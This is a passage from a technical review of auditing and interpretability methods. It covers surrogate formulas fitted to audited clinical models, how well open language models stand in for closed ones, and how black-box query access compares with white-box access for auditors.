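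GPT-6 Astra found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. All three misses were on one model, a logistic regression in which the effect of a visuospatial disorder was reversed, the smallest of the planted reversals. A script written to detect the flaws found all 24, but the people who wrote it knew what to look for. The prompt also helped GPT-6 Astra by naming the three kinds of flaw. Nobody knows how it would do on a kind the prompt doesn't mention.

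Each audit also produced a surrogate, a formula with linear terms, hinges and products of two inputs. Liu and Yang tested the surrogates on the real records of 7,686 later patients, so the scores measure performance on realistic inputs rather than masked ones. For comparison, an analyst fitted a simpler formula of 42 terms, nearly all additive.

| Audited model | R² of the audit's surrogate | R² of the analyst's surrogate |
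| --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Additive model with up to ten interactions | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 |

The lowest mean R² for any one model was 0.923, for a neural network. Liu and Yang also ran the audit on the two unflawed neural networks with access to their weights, and the mean R² was 0.951, compared with 0.947 from queries alone.

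These scores are high, but the models were easy to approximate. The analyst's nearly additive formula already reached 0.959, so little interaction was left to find. All eight unflawed models also predicted the outcomes about equally well, with AUCs between 0.789 and 0.794, so a hospital would have no reason to prefer the neural network, which was the hardest to explain. The surrogates were also long, with a median of 128 terms. Liu and Yang say people can test such a formula but not read it at a glance, and the 200-term explanations of language models had the same problem.

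The lists of problems needed a lot of sorting. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 655 failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed beforehand. Most of these were real but too small to count, or held only for some patients, and 164 were not in the model at all. When a model had a planted flaw, the audit nearly always listed it first. On models without one, 21 of 24 audits still reported at least one problem. A faithful description of a model also includes the noise it has learned. Of the 601 unexpected relationships that the audits listed in the unflawed models, 11% held in the later patients, compared with 6% for random pairs of inputs.

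### An open model in place of a closed one

Researchers usually can't look inside a commercial language model, so many study an open one and hope that the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) measured how far they do. In that paper, a "surrogate" is a complete language model used in place of another, not a simple formula fitted to it, so "stand-in" is the clearer word here.

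The study compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Its main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage. For each question, the study recorded the model's log-odds of "yes", then removed one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded the change. Agreement between two models is the squared correlation of these numbers. This is more lenient than R², because a model whose log-odds are always twice the other's still scores 1.

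The median agreement over all pairs was 0.718 for the log-odds, 0.451 for the effects of removing sentences, and 0.168 for the effects of removing single words. Random noise doesn't explain the 0.451, since repeated measurements of the same effects agreed at 0.913 or better. In seven versions of the test, using several datasets, agreement on predictions was higher than agreement on effects in 360 of 385 comparisons.

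Part of the gap comes from the questions having two possible answers. Suppose two models both give log-odds near +4 when the answer is yes and near −4 when it is no, and the remaining variation in their log-odds is unrelated, with a variance of 4 in each model. Their squared correlation over all questions is $(16/20)^2 = 0.64$, although they agree only on the answer. Computing the correlation separately for each correct answer removes this effect.

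| Questions | Agreement on log-odds | Agreement on effects of removal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| Correct answer is yes | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| Correct answer is no | 0.407 | 0.429 |
| Yes, and both models are right | 0.214 | 0.559 |
| No, and both models are right | 0.197 | 0.508 |

The gap nearly disappears among cases with the same answer, and it reverses among cases that both models get right. The reversal is also weak evidence, because keeping only correct answers narrows the range of the log-odds, which tends to lower their correlation. The results still support the finding that two models giving the same answer often rely on different sentences, but not the claim that they agree much better on predictions.

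For open models, Chlenski and colleagues could also see how the internals responded. Removing a sentence moves the model's final list of activations by some $\Delta z$, and the log-odds change by

$$\Delta \ell = \lVert \Delta z\rVert \, \lVert v\rVert \cos(\Delta z, v),$$

where $v$ is the direction that separates "yes" from "no". Models agreed well on how far a removal moves the activations (a median of 0.843) but poorly on whether it moves them towards "yes" (0.201). If a removal moves two models equally far, but with a cosine of 0.3 in one and −0.1 in the other, it raises the log-odds of "yes" in the first and lowers them in the second. The sentence had therefore supported "no" in the first model and "yes" in the second.

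Attention weights agreed most closely between models, with a median of 0.904. But one model's attention weights predicted almost nothing about the effects of removing words in another (median 0.002), although many people read these weights as a record of which words are important to a model. This comparison doesn't directly test whether attention explains the model it comes from. However, when two models' attention weights are this similar, one set can't predict the effects of removal much better than the other. For a pair at both medians, the second model's own attention weights could account for at most about 12% of the variance in its responses.

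Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen 2.5 14B as a stand-in to guess which sentence of a passage mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of prompts where one sentence supported Qwen's answer most strongly, the guess was right 82% of the time, while choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question was right 63% of the time. On the other prompts, Qwen's guess was right 47% of the time. The prompts average only about eight removable pieces, so removing each one and querying GPT-4o directly takes about nine queries. A stand-in therefore saves effort mainly on long prompts.

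### What remains possible for closed models

Asking GPT-4o directly works because its interface returns log-probabilities for the most likely tokens. According to Chlenski and colleagues, the Claude and GPT-5 families don't return them, so they left both out of the study. With text alone, one can repeat a question and count the answers, but this is insensitive when the model is nearly certain. If removing a sentence lowers the probability of "yes" from 0.99 to 0.98, the log-odds fall by 0.7. But in 100 repetitions, that adds only one "no" on average, which is indistinguishable from chance. One can still measure large effects, the effects of realistic edits, and the fidelity of any surrogate fitted to the answers.

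Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that evidence from queries definitely describes the system itself, while other evidence is less conclusive. An attribution graph describes a replacement model. A file of weights may not be the version that customers use, and it doesn't include the filters and hidden instructions that a company adds around its model. A query to the product tests the version in use along with these additions. An auditor can also reuse a test after the company retrains the model. Cen and Alur therefore treat black-box access as the minimum for an audit, though not always enough.

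Casper and colleagues describe the same fact as a drawback, because an auditor who can only query the product can't study the model apart from its filters. Both views are right, but they answer different questions, since a customer who was refused a loan needs to know about the whole system and an engineer fixing that system needs to know which part caused the refusal.

When an auditor can both read a model's internals and query it, it makes sense to use each kind of method for what it can do with little compute. Suppose she has a neural network with 200 columns. She can run one backward pass per record to shortlist the columns where small changes matter, then use queries to see what larger, realistic changes to those columns do. She can measure the R² of any formula she writes down on real records that she didn't use for fitting. She needs patching only for questions about the computation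 itself, such as whether removing a step is safe. *How to train your model organism* similarly recommends testing the tools by evaluating white-box methods together with black-box outputs, since an auditor who can read activations can almost certainly send prompts as well.

Companies could give auditors white-box access without giving away their weights. Casper and colleagues propose either an interface through which auditors run white-box methods on the company's own servers, or secure rooms on its premises, similar to the on-site access nuclear inspectors already have. The interface would need limits, because some combinations of activations and weights would let an auditor reconstruct the model. An auditor could compute gradients and patch activations, then send the same inputs through the public product. If the outputs differed, she would know that a filter, a hidden instruction or a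 different version of the model was affecting what customers see.
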